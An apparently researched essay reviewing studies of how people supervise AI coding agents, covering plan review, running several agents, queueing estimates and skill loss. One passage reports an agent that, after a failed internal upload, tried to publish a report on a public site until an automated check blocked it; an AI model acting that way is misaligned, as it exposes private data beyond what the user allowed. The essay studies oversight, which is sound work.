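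Users who knew their subject could hand over longer stretches of work. Each message from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Expertise meant knowledge of the task, so an accountant who had never used Python but could state exactly which rules a script must enforce counted as an expert. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. However, the model rated expertise partly by how precisely people gave directions, so the measure may account for some of the link. The study also counted decisions but not their difficulty, and one decision about a plan can take more thought than ten about commands.

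### Why users reject more plans than commands

In Anthropic's August data, people rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission requests, as one would expect if they read plans more carefully.

Users would have good reason to read plans more carefully than permission requests. If each rejection saved 15 minutes of repair, reading would on average avoid almost six minutes of repair per plan but only 27 seconds per permission request. A plan also arrives just after the user has described the task, when she still remembers what she wanted and may not have started anything else. And a plan is usually in ordinary language, while a command may be hard to understand even for someone who tries.

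But that calculation counts every rejection as a caught mistake, which the usage data don't show. Plans may simply need changing more often, because a short request leaves out much of what the user knows, such as which files other programs share. If 40% of plans and 3% of commands needed changing, someone who read both with equal care would produce nearly the same figures. A user may also reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach or has just thought of an extra feature. And people who ask for a plan may have harder tasks or be more careful to begin with.

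Anthropic doesn't report how many rejected plans contained errors or how many approved ones did. In its test of dangerous commands, the experimenters knew which request was dangerous, so they could count the misses. A similar test for plans would need plans with known flaws. Two groups of researchers have tried this outside Claude Code.

### Plausible plans with mistakes in them

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. Some participants could edit the agent's plan and others had to accept it. Within each group, some approved or corrected every action and others let the agent run. Three of the six plans were flawed.

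Most people trusted the flawed plans. Between 79% and 97% of participants who could not edit a plan believed it would lead to the right outcome. In one task, which was to buy euros and sell dollars, the plan put both transactions in a single step. The agent could take only one action per step, so it always skipped one. Nobody who had to accept the plan got a correct result. Of those who could edit it, only 10% to 13% did, even though a tutorial had explained the one-action limit.

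On the three tasks where the agent's plan was perfect, editing also lowered the plan's average quality from 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8 on a five-point scale. On one of these tasks, setting an alarm, the share of correct results dropped from about 92% to 79%. A reviewer who feels she ought to change something can therefore make a good plan worse.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, and a modern agent would probably handle the formatting flaw in the currency plan. Participants were also paid online workers with no money at stake beyond small bonuses, so developers reviewing plans for their own projects may not misplace their trust as often. But better agents make flawed plans rarer, and people look less thoroughly for rare problems.

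One possible remedy is to make people think before they accept a plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. After forming a first impression, one group had to identify the assumptions behind a step in the plan. Another had to choose the most important step and say what would happen if it failed. A third group did both, and a control group clicked to proceed.

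In the raw results, people who were asked to identify assumptions accepted the fewest flawed outputs, and people who were asked to imagine a failure accepted the most. The difference between those two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed reliably from the control group, which was asked no question.

A further analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, may contain a coding error that swapped right and wrong answers. In it, the group given the assumptions question had less than half the control group's odds of judging an output correctly, which suggests the question did harm. But the analysis also ranks all four groups in exactly the reverse of their raw order, and it makes flawed outputs look easier to judge than sound ones, although the raw figures show they were harder. Swapped answers would explain both reversals and would mean the question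 helped considerably. Confirming the error would require rechecking the data.

The experiment also differs from an ordinary plan review because the draft already existed when people saw the plan. In separate interviews with 12 people, Ghosh and colleagues found that only four read the plan first, while five went straight to the draft. If an agent waits for approval before it starts work, there is no draft yet for people to read instead of the plan.

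### Sound plans and wrong actions

An agent can also depart from a good plan. In He and colleagues' experiment, participants ended up with a top-quality plan 717 times, and the agent still produced a wrong result in 235 of those cases, about a third. Almost all these failures came from wrong details, such as an incorrect value, or from steps where the agent produced no valid action.

Approving each action caught some of these errors. In the task about a trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Participants who let the agent run got a correct result 3% to 6% of the time, compared with 22% to 23% for those who approved each action. Even so, more than three-quarters of those who approved each action got a wrong result, although they saw the agent's choice and could have changed it. Across all six tasks, the four groups got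 between 47% and 56% right, with no reliable difference between them.

Plan approval therefore needs a later check, by a person or by software. Claude Code's auto mode can provide part of that check automatically. In an example from Anthropic's own staff, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. The automated check blocked this and prompted the user to decide what to do. After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval.

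Such exceptions seem uncommon. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions contained at least one refusal. But the check mainly looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If the agent put the dark-mode colour in the wrong file, the check would probably let it through, and the developer would have to notice the mistake herself.

### How experienced users step in

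People seem to move towards supervision by exception as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with about 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with about ten sessions.

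Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing a request, so she rarely has to interrupt it, but once she turns off approvals, interrupting is the only way to stop it. Anthropic sees experienced users' higher interruption rate as a sign that they are still monitoring the agent.

That may be right, but interruptions remain rare. If users interrupt 9% of turns and a typical session has four turns, there is about one interruption every three sessions. Not all interruptions correct a mistake. About a third supplied missing technical information or a correction, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have trusted it more from the start.

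Users who interrupt an agent equally often can differ in how closely they watch it. One might read every line the agent prints, which is the sort of monitoring vigilance researchers found tiring, while another works on something else and looks up occasionally. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds, too short to do much else, while the longest 0.1% of turns ran for more than 45 minutes. Supervision by exception probably allows real rest, or time for other work, only on the longer turns.

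Most of these data date from before auto mode became the default, when users had to choose to turn approvals off. A beginner can now start on her first day by stepping in only when needed, even though she hasn't had the hundreds of sessions in which earlier users learned when to do so.

### Agents that don't know when to ask

Supervision by exception also depends on the agent recognising when it needs a person. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. This suggests Claude can tell to some extent when it is uncertain. But Anthropic warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as plan mode may affect how often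 it stops.

*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang et al., 2026) presents a system that organises university seminars and tries to learn when to ask its user. Suppose a student named Lee wants to invite four speakers. The agent proposes emailing them all to ask when they are available, shows which of Lee's written policies led to that plan, and drafts the emails once he approves. One speaker asks to present by Zoom, which no policy covers, so the agent stops and asks Lee. He allows it, and the system adds a rule so that it won't have to ask again.

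In a test on 100 messages, the part of the system that spots such cases was right 93% of the time when it could see the policies. That accuracy can still produce many needless questions. Suppose only 5 in 100 messages need Lee, and the system is right 93% of the time both for those messages and for the rest. It would flag about five messages correctly and seven unnecessarily. If Lee got used to needless questions, he might stop reading them carefully, as people do with permission requests.

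Ten people, all daily users of generative AI, tried the system on simulated seminars over two consecutive days. Their comfort with letting it plan rose from about 5 to 6.5 on a seven-point scale, and with letting it draft emails from about 5.7 to 6.8. They were much more cautious about letting it send emails without approval, though their comfort with this rose from about 3 to 4.3. Comfort did not rise significantly for emails asking a speaker to clarify something, because people wanted to judge for themselves what to ask.

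Long and colleagues then had two organisers use the system for three real events over 4 to 12 days. The organisers said it helped them keep track of replies, and one said it saved a lot of time. Both still approved every action, so the deployments show that they were willing to let the agent prepare emails, but not that they would let it act alone. One found real life more complicated than the simulations and went back to simulating to refine the policies.

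Greater comfort can mean that people have learned what the agent does well, or that they have stopped checking. One participant in the laboratory study trusted the system to flag problems and said, "I skim". Skimming is sensible if the flags are reliable, but the study included no planted errors to test whether people who felt more comfortable missed more of them.

Delegation can also grow without a matching rise in trust. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI*, Chiatti, Matteucci and Schiaffonati (2026) asked 56 people, mostly computer science students, to judge an AI system's answers about seven videos. After each one, participants said whether they would reject the AI's help on a similar task, use it but check the result, or delegate fully. They chose to check in 59% of cases and to delegate fully in 12%. Even when they gave the highest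 trust rating, they chose to check 58% of the time.

The odds of choosing a more hands-off option rose by about 22% with each successive video, even after accounting for trust. Chiatti and colleagues can't tell whether people were learning, getting tired or forming a habit. More than half of the participants also saw the videos in the same order, so the later videos may have been ones where delegation seemed safer. The tasks were hypothetical, so people might behave differently when checking takes real effort.

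### The effort of reviewing a plan

Planning carefully can be hard work. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 297 workers each wrote two professional briefs with AI. For the first brief, prompts required half of them to specify their goals and divide the task into parts before the AI wrote a draft. These workers wrote better briefs than the rest, even after the prompts were removed. But they found the work more mentally demanding and the AI less helpful.

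Only some of the research on plans and exceptions measured effort at all:

| Source | What it measured besides effort | What it found about effort |
|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Trust and accuracy | Editing plans and approving actions both raised workload |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Acceptance of flawed outputs | Workload did not differ between groups |
| Kewenig and colleagues | Writing quality and recall | Setting goals and dividing the task raised mental load |
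| Long and colleagues | Comfort and reliance | Effort fell from 3.2 to 1.9 out of 7 between sessions, just short of statistical significance |
| Chiatti and colleagues | Trust and intended delegation | Not measured |
| Anthropic's two usage studies | Decisions, approvals and interruptions | Not measured |

The fall in effort with DoubleAgents may have come from practice, since people did the same kind of task twice and there was no comparison group. Ghosh and colleagues' result suggests that a few well-chosen questions needn't make plan review noticeably more tiring. But their participants were already reading long drafts, which may have hidden the small extra load the questions added.

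He and colleagues came closest to comparing plan-level with step-level supervision, and their results don't favour the plan level. Participants who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration than those who accepted them. Approving actions affected two other NASA-TLX scales, effort and people's ratings of their own performance. With both kinds of involvement, workload was higher and people were less confident in the results.

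Plan review had little chance to save effort on these tasks, however. Each task needed only a handful of actions, but its plan had more than ten steps and sub-steps. One participant called the plans "far, far too detailed". Reviewing such a plan takes longer than approving the few actions it leads to. For the developer with the dark-mode bug, reviewing a four-line plan could well be less work than answering 20 permission requests.

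## Supervising several agents at once

Once the developer with the dark-mode bug has approved the agent's plan, she has nothing to do for several minutes at a time. She could rest, or start a second agent on a printing bug and a third on the user manual. While she is checking whether the manual describes the right version, the first agent asks which of two colour files to change. She makes far fewer decisions per task than if she approved every step. But each decision now concerns a different task from the last, so she has to recall what that agent was doing before she can answer.

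### Where the saved minutes go

AI companies encourage people to supervise several agents at once. On the same day in February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released products for managing teams of agents that run in parallel, according to Ars Technica's *AI companies want you to stop chatting with bots* (2026).

Users can also feel drawn to start more agents. In the newsletter Import AI (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described agents that had read more research papers than he could. He wrote that the sense of how much more work they could be doing "gnaws at me". That strain comes from work he hasn't started, so more capable agents may well make it worse.

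Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025. For most kinds of task, they reported spending slightly less time and producing a good deal more with Claude than without it. They estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude wouldn't have happened otherwise. One researcher ran many copies of Claude at once, each trying a different approach to the same problem.

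Anthropic couldn't tell whether people spent the saved time on more tasks, on reviewing Claude's output or away from work. The 27% figure suggests that at least some of it went into extra work, as in Ranganathan and Ye's field study, but all these figures are the employees' own estimates.

### How many agents one person can keep busy

Engineers who study how one person controls several robots call the number she can keep busy at once the *fan-out*. The computer scientists Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich estimated it from two times. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. *Interaction time* is how long a person needs to get it working well again. Then

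*fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time*

Economists use a similar ratio for how many workers one expert can help.

In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a correct solution with the agent took 27.9 minutes. The user worked for 12.5 of those minutes and the agent worked alone for the other 15.4, so the fan-out is 27.9 / 12.5, or about 2.2. Two agents would take up 25 of the user's 27.9 minutes, and a third would raise the total to 37.5, more than the user has available.

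The formula assumes that no agent ever needs her while she is busy with another. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell, who studied how many drones one operator could control, added three kinds of delay. A drone may wait while the operator recalls its situation, while she deals with another drone, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. Adding these delays to the interaction time gives

*fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

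With no waiting, this equals the first formula. Suppose each coding task needs four exchanges between the developer and the agent. If she takes a minute to recall the task at each exchange, the fan-out falls from 2.2 to 1.9. If the agent also waits two minutes each time while she finishes with another agent, the fan-out falls to 1.6. If she also takes a minute to notice each request, it falls to 1.5.

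In Cummings and Mitchell's simulations, such delays lowered the predicted number of drones one operator could control by up to 67%, mostly because operators failed to notice that a drone needed them. Even when the drones largely ran themselves and the operator stepped in only for exceptions, the number fell by 36%. AI agents usually send a notification when they have a question, which should shorten that delay, but an agent that has misunderstood its task and confidently carries on doesn't send one.

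More capable agents can work alone for longer. In the six months before Anthropic's survey, the number of actions Claude Code took before it needed human input doubled from about 10 to about 20. If that also doubled the neglect time in the coding example and left the interaction time unchanged, the fan-out would rise from 2.2 to 3.5. But an agent that works twice as long may also produce twice as much to review. If the interaction time doubles too, the fan-out stays at 2.2.

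### What each extra agent adds

Someone who runs as many agents as the formula allows has no free time, so the fan-out is a poor target for anyone trying to avoid fatigue. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, can show how quickly free time disappears.

Suppose each task still needs four exchanges, with the same average times, but agents need her at random moments and exchanges vary randomly in length. Let *r* be the interaction time divided by the neglect time, here 0.81. The share of time in which no agent needs her is 1 / (1 + *r*) with one agent and 1 / (1 + 2*r* + 2*r*²) with two. Longer versions of the formula cover three and four agents.

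| Agents | Tasks finished per hour | Time when no agent needs her | Average free stretch | Time each agent spends waiting for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2 | 55% | 3.9 minutes | 45% |
| 2 | 3.6 | 25% | 1.9 minutes | 54% |
| 3 | 4.3 | 9% | 1.3 minutes | 63% |
| 4 | 4.7 | 3% | 1.0 minute | 70% |

The second agent is probably worth having. The third raises the supervisor's output by about a fifth but takes away most of her remaining free time, and the fourth adds very little. Her free time also comes in stretches too short for a rest.

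These figures assume that switching between agents takes no time. If recalling the task adds a minute to every exchange once she has two agents, she finishes 3.0 tasks per hour instead of 3.6, and the share of time when no agent needs her falls from 25% to 18%.

If she ran three agents and lost no time switching between them, she would deal with about 17 exchanges an hour. If she instead ran one agent, approved 20 requests per task and finished two tasks an hour, she would answer 40 requests an hour. She therefore makes fewer decisions with three agents than under step-level supervision, but most of them require a change of subject. Whether that is more or less tiring depends on how hard the switches are, which can't be determined from the model. In BCG's survey, self-rated productivity was highest among people who used three AI tools, though someone can use three tools without running three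 agents.

### Six agent hours for each employee hour

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own staff, gives the most detailed figures on working with many agents. It reports that by August 2026, interactive agents, which employees start and direct themselves, worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. In research groups the ratio was 19 to 1.

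This doesn't mean that each employee was watching six agents. *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains that the count includes subagents, which are agents directed by another agent. An employee who deals with one agent while it manages five others can therefore generate six agent hours in an hour. The study also assumes that everyone works 40 hours a week, so a six-to-one ratio means 240 agent hours per employee each week. Spread over all 168 hours of the week, that averages 1.4 agents at a time.

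Agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the time waiting for a person, according to Park and to Dominguez (2026), in *The Agent Workforce Kit*. In Fortune's article on the study, the figure is also 80% of elapsed session time, but in the attached summary it is 80% of session *delays*. That would be a much weaker claim, because people could cause most delays even if delays were rare.

The 80% is hard to interpret without knowing whether it includes nights. Suppose an employee leaves a session open for 24 hours, and the agent works for 4.8 of the 8 hours she is at her desk. The agent is idle for 80% of the full day but only 40% of the working day. Park reports that the count of agent hours leaves out any wait longer than 30 minutes, but it is unclear whether the 80% does too. If it does, it excludes nights and long meetings, and agents were idle for most of the time that people were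 using them.

Under this rule, the six-to-one ratio may also overstate how long agents were actively working. If agent hours include waits shorter than 30 minutes, and agents spent 80% of those hours waiting, they worked for only about 1.2 hours per employee hour.

### Whether an idle agent costs anything

Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle employee still draws a salary, but an agent waiting for an answer generates no text and uses little computing power. The main drawback is delay, which matters when someone needs the result soon. If the developer won't release the printing fix until Friday, it makes no difference whether the agent working on it waits ten minutes or two hours on Tuesday.

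Letting agents sit idle most of the time may be sensible. In the queueing example, if one person had six agents open, the agents would wait about 80% of the time. She would finish hardly more work than with four, but leaving the extra agents waiting would do little harm as long as she didn't feel obliged to answer them. While an agent waits, though, she gradually forgets what it was doing, and colleagues may change the code it was working on. Still, her attention is the scarce resource, and keeping every agent busy would use it up fastest.

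Agents can also be slow for reasons unrelated to people. Blahunka (2026), in *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, timed an overnight run in which Claude Code agents built 11 features of a phone app, one after another. A manager agent approved each plan and merged the finished work. The AI model was working for only 26% of the 14.6-hour run. The rest went to activities such as building and testing the app, and to gaps between messages. After some changes to the setup, the next run produced twice as many features.

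This can't be compared directly with the 80%, because Anthropic's count of agent hours includes the time an agent spends using tools, such as running tests. But it shows that there can be plenty of room to speed up agents without adding to the person's work. An arrangement like Blahunka's could also spare her most of the switching, since one agent would handle the routine exchanges and she would review all the results together. She would then depend on the managing agent to notice mistakes.

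### More output than anyone could read

Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck for what agents produce. To show the size of the problem, they estimated how long employees would need to read everything their agents wrote. They converted the output into words and assumed a reading speed of 250 words per minute. Hochstein gives the results for four groups:

| Group | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
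|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

An engineer who did nothing but read for 40 hours would get through less than a tenth of it. Engineers therefore cannot read every step at this volume, however alert they are.

Engineers probably don't have to read most of that output. Agents write progress notes, drafts and code that they later replace, and a person may only need the last version. But the 424 hours understates how long checking the output would take, because it assumes a reading speed of 250 words per minute. That is normal for ordinary prose, and working out whether code is correct takes much longer. The table is better evidence that people must choose what to look at than of how hard they work.

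Choosing which agent to answer first is difficult when they all present their requests in the same way. The title of Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, comes from an employee's description of the job. An engineer quoted by Hochstein compared the agents to children who sound equally alarmed whether they want a juice box opened or are bleeding from a cut finger. Hochstein connects this to an older paper on automation, *Ten challenges for making automation a "team player"*, which argues that a machine needs some model of what the people around it are doing. Without one, an agent can't determine whether its question is worth an interruption.

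The developer in the example has the same problem. She can leave a question about which colour file to change until she has finished with the manual, but she needs to answer one about deleting customer records right away. If both arrive as identical notifications, she has to open each one to see whether it is urgent, and by then she has already switched tasks.

### Meta-work

Anthropic's employees have responded by building systems to manage their agents. Wilmers and colleagues call this *meta-work*, which includes writing instructions for agents, planning multi-agent runs, building monitors and having one agent review another's output. One employee built an agent that sorts requests from other agents by urgency. Between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive sessions. The share was highest in infrastructure, at 29%, according to Hochstein.

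According to Park, an automated classifier produced these percentages from 2,000 one-line summaries of chats. They are shares of sessions, so they don't show how many hours people spent on meta-work. A ten-minute session to adjust a monitor counts as much as an afternoon spent on a product. The classifier may also have mislabeled some sessions, since one line gives little information.

Meta-work can reduce switching, but the time it saves has to make up for the time it takes. Suppose the developer spends five hours building a monitor that answers routine questions and saves her ten minutes a day. She gets her time back after 30 working days, provided her agents and tools don't change before then. She can also build the monitor in one stretch at a time she chooses, which Bailey and Konstan's experiment suggests is less disruptive than answering questions in the middle of something else. But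 the work is still demanding, since it involves the kind of planning that raised mental load in Kewenig and colleagues' experiment. The monitor can also introduce a new kind of error by treating an urgent request as routine, and she may not notice until much later.

The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports, and technical staff who don't manage anyone spend 16% more. Some of the increase has nothing to do with agents, because the company tripled in size in a year and larger companies need more coordination. But the extra meetings affect how much rest people get. Hochstein quotes a remark in the study that a break from managing agents "typically looks like jumping into a meeting".

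Commits per engineer rose at the same time, reaching 5.1 times their December 2025 level, according to Dominguez, who trusts that figure less than any other in the study. Even a threefold increase could offset any effort agents save on each commit.

### Outside Anthropic

Anthropic is an unusual place to study this. It makes the agents, its staff get new models early, and one employee described an "eternal pressure" to move fast and use Claude for everything. Such pressure could lead people to run too many agents even if the agents were easy to supervise. The company also sells access to Claude, so it has an interest in customers running more agents.

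A second study, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), published in November, drew on 66 interviews about how AI was changing work at 58 companies that use Claude. People described few layoffs but less hiring, and said that the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around it. That fits the move towards managing agents at Anthropic, but only loosely, because a company can reorganise roles without asking anyone to supervise several agents. The main findings concern jobs and organisation, so they are little help in judging whether attention has become the bottleneck elsewhere. The study also isn't an independent check, because all three authors worked on the October study and every company was already a customer.

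Agent hours, waiting times and meta-work show how much there is to attend to, and the employees' remarks suggest that some of them find it a strain, but neither study's findings measure fatigue. An employee with six agents open may be exhausted, or may be paying attention to only one. Wu and colleagues' survey comes closer to measuring effort, since tracking changes across files, sessions or agents ranked among the most demanding parts of supervision. But it doesn't separate people who run several agents from those who follow one agent through many files.

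## What supervisors lose when they stop following each step

Someone who supervises plans and results makes fewer decisions than someone who approves each step, but also sees less of how the work gets done. Suppose the developer with the dark-mode bug has worked this way for six months. The labels vanish again, this time only on one customer's machine, and the agent fails three times to fix them. She has to find the fault herself, in code she hasn't edited since spring. If that has become much harder for her, the easier months weakened her ability to debug the code, and her workload ratings would not have shown it.

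### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in industrial plants and aircraft. Designers often see people as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator's main duties are then to watch the system and take over when it fails, and automation makes both harder.

An experienced operator adjusts a plant with a few well-judged actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct back and forth. This skill fades without use, so a veteran who has mostly watched the automation may handle the plant like a beginner. Knowledge of how the plant works also becomes harder to recall. Someone who has only watched may never acquire that knowledge, because people learn it by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of people who had once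 run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

The operator also knows less about the current state of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. Someone who has to take over at once has no time for that. She takes over only when something has gone wrong, so she needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

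Watching is difficult too. Attention lapses, as it did in Mackworth's experiments, and automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. Having operators keep a log was the classic way to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without taking them in. Bainbridge called such jobs "very boring but very responsible". At one plant, managers had to be there at night to keep the operators from switching the process to manual.

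Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or, if that isn't possible, having them practise on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

A developer supervising an agent usually has more time to deal with a fault than a pilot does. She can often restore yesterday's version before studying what went wrong, much as Bainbridge recommended shutting a process down automatically when that is simple and cheap. Not knowing the current state of the work should therefore hurt her less than it hurts a pilot, unless the agent has done something she can't reverse, such as emailing customers. Losing skill, however, could hurt her just as much.

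### What happens when automation fails

The *out-of-the-loop problem* is the difficulty people have noticing and correcting a failure after automation has been doing the work. In an experiment published in 1995, people did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge to a decision, until the system failed. When automation had left people less aware of the situation, they took longer to make decisions after the failure. People who had kept more control lost less awareness. The researchers concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

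*From Here to Autonomy* (2017) calls the wider pattern an "automation conundrum," in which, as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable, people become less aware of what is happening and less able to take over.

A 2014 meta-analysis tested how general this is by combining 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it took over more of the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues described (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), or did more of the work within one of them.

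The experiments used very different tasks and measures, so the researchers compared rankings. Within each experiment, they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by result, and treated differences that weren't statistically significant as ties. They then calculated a correlation called Kendall's tau, which is +1 if the two rankings agree completely, −1 if one reverses the other, and 0 if there is no relationship. For example, if people did better in the most automated of three conditions and equally well in the other two, tau is about 0.82. The averages were:

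| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance on a second task at the same time | 8 | +0.29 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Performance after the automation failed and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |

More automation therefore helped more when it worked and did more harm when it failed.

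The evidence that automation reduces workload is weaker than it looks. Workload fell in six of the 12 experiments, didn't change in four, and rose in two. The meta-analysis gives a p-value of about 0.05 for the average, but its test statistic (t = −1.28) corresponds to about 0.11. In the 1995 navigation experiment, awareness differed between degrees of automation but workload did not reliably differ, so people can evidently lose track of the work without finding it much easier.

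Supervisors lost the most when automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation between automation and performance after a failure was −0.90. However, only two of the six measured performance after a failure, and both came from the group that produced the meta-analysis. A larger loss at this boundary is plausible, since people remember their own choices better than choices made for them, but two experiments can't establish that most of the harm occurs there.

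If the boundary is real, the developer crosses it well before she moves to plan-level supervision. A co-pilot already begins to choose for her when it suggests a fix. Under step-level supervision, an agent chooses every action and she can only veto it. She gives up that veto when she moves to plan-level supervision. Moving from writing code to approving an agent's code may therefore reduce her awareness more than moving from approving steps to approving plans. None of the 18 experiments tested this comparison.

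One exception was *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which examined intermediate degrees of automation as a way to keep people involved. Its participants were more aware of the situation at the levels the meta-analysis ranked as more automated, and they did about equally well after a failure regardless of level.

Most of the experiments used students, who practised the task only briefly. They could lose track of the situation during a session, but had no long-practised skill that could decline. The meta-analysis supports Bainbridge's point about knowledge of the current state, but does not show how much skill an expert loses over years of supervising.

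### More finished, less understood

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* provides more recent evidence on how much of an agent's work people understand. The 20 professionals in the study had 30 minutes to use a coding agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The task came from a real hiring assessment and contained a trap: the data didn't record who had left.

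An agent left to itself usually invented a label for "leavers" from some of the data and then predicted that label from the same data. For example, it might count people whose meeting hours had dropped as leavers, and then find that a drop in meeting hours predicts leaving. The resulting accuracy of around 90% or more doesn't show that the agent can predict who will leave.

Two researchers rated how much of the work each participant had kept rather than delegated. Participants who kept more tended to submit less complete work (ρ = −0.59) but understand it better (ρ = 0.73). One designer sent the agent only two prompts, one containing the task description and one asking whether the result met the requirements. The submission was complete, but the designer couldn't answer any of the questions about how it worked.

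Fifteen people submitted a trained model, and 11 of those models contained the circular error. None of the 11 people noticed it, even though four were experts. One expert handed the work to three subagents, ran out of time to review the result and scored zero on understanding.

The correlations don't show that involvement caused the understanding. Experts tended to steer the agent more closely, and they may have understood the analysis better because they already knew the subject. The time limit also made people choose between finishing and understanding, a conflict that a longer deadline would have reduced. People who understood more did not produce reliably more valid work (62% compared with 51%, a difference that could be due to chance). The researchers present the findings as hypotheses for larger studies.

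Some of the missed errors had little to do with agents. Participants also reviewed a prepared analysis without AI. Most noticed mistakes that were plain from the text, but nobody noticed that one passage explained a negative correlation that was only −0.005. To catch this, they had to compare the claim with the number, which people can fail to do no matter who wrote the analysis.

People were also poor at predicting how closely they would supervise. Seven of the 12 novices were less involved than they had said beforehand they preferred to be. Their stated preferences were about their usual work, so the unfamiliar task may explain part of the gap. Still, a developer who intends to follow an agent's work closely may not notice how little of it she follows.

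### Practising with AI

Losing a skill is different from understanding one piece of work badly. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of skill loss. School students who practised mathematics with unrestricted ChatGPT did better during practice but worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of full answers prevented the loss. After months of using AI, experienced doctors found fewer precancerous growths in colonoscopies done without it.

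The doctors are the closer parallel to the developer, since they already had the skill. Their decline over several months could have had other causes, such as a change in patients. But the doctors still carried out the examinations themselves, so if AI did cause the decline, a person can lose skill while working with something much like a co-pilot.

Maier and colleagues then tested ways to prevent such losses in an experiment in which 704 people practised fraction arithmetic. In the groups with AI, an assistant explained how to approach each problem and gave the full answer only on request. Between problems, some participants saw how much help they had been requesting and what that meant for their skills, and were asked to consider whether they understood the method. Some earned points for working independently: 10 for a correct answer with no help or only general guidance, 5 if they had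 used an intermediate result, and 1 if they had requested the full answer. Everyone then took a test without AI.

The feedback cut the odds of requesting a full answer by about half (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of success on the test (odds ratio 1.51). If people would otherwise have answered 60% of the test correctly, that increase would bring them to about 69%. The points had no detectable effect on either outcome.

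This is good evidence that people can keep access to an AI system and still learn more by using it differently. The feedback may have worked because people solved more problems themselves, or because the prompts to reflect helped directly. The experiment also covered only a short period of practice with a simple skill, whereas the developer needs to keep a complex skill that she uses less and less.

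### "Oversight degrades the overseer"

Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". A person who uses an agent has to pursue her own goal while judging the agent's actions, keeping track of its plan and foreseeing harm. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that would have kept her skills and knowledge fresh. She starts to rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan says or that code is correct because it passes the tests.

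Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem could get worse over time. AI developers often train their systems on human feedback. If a tired reviewer quickly approves a weak plan and the developer counts the approval as a success, the next version may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careful review even less likely. The mechanism is plausible, but the researchers present it as a risk and don't measure it in a working system.

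Their evidence doesn't fully support their slogan. They ran no experiments, and many of the studies they cite concern people who used AI to do their work, such as writing essays. Those studies suggest that people lose skill when they stop practising, but don't show that overseeing an agent does any harm beyond the lost practice. A developer who supervises agents in the morning and writes code by hand in the afternoon might lose very little skill.

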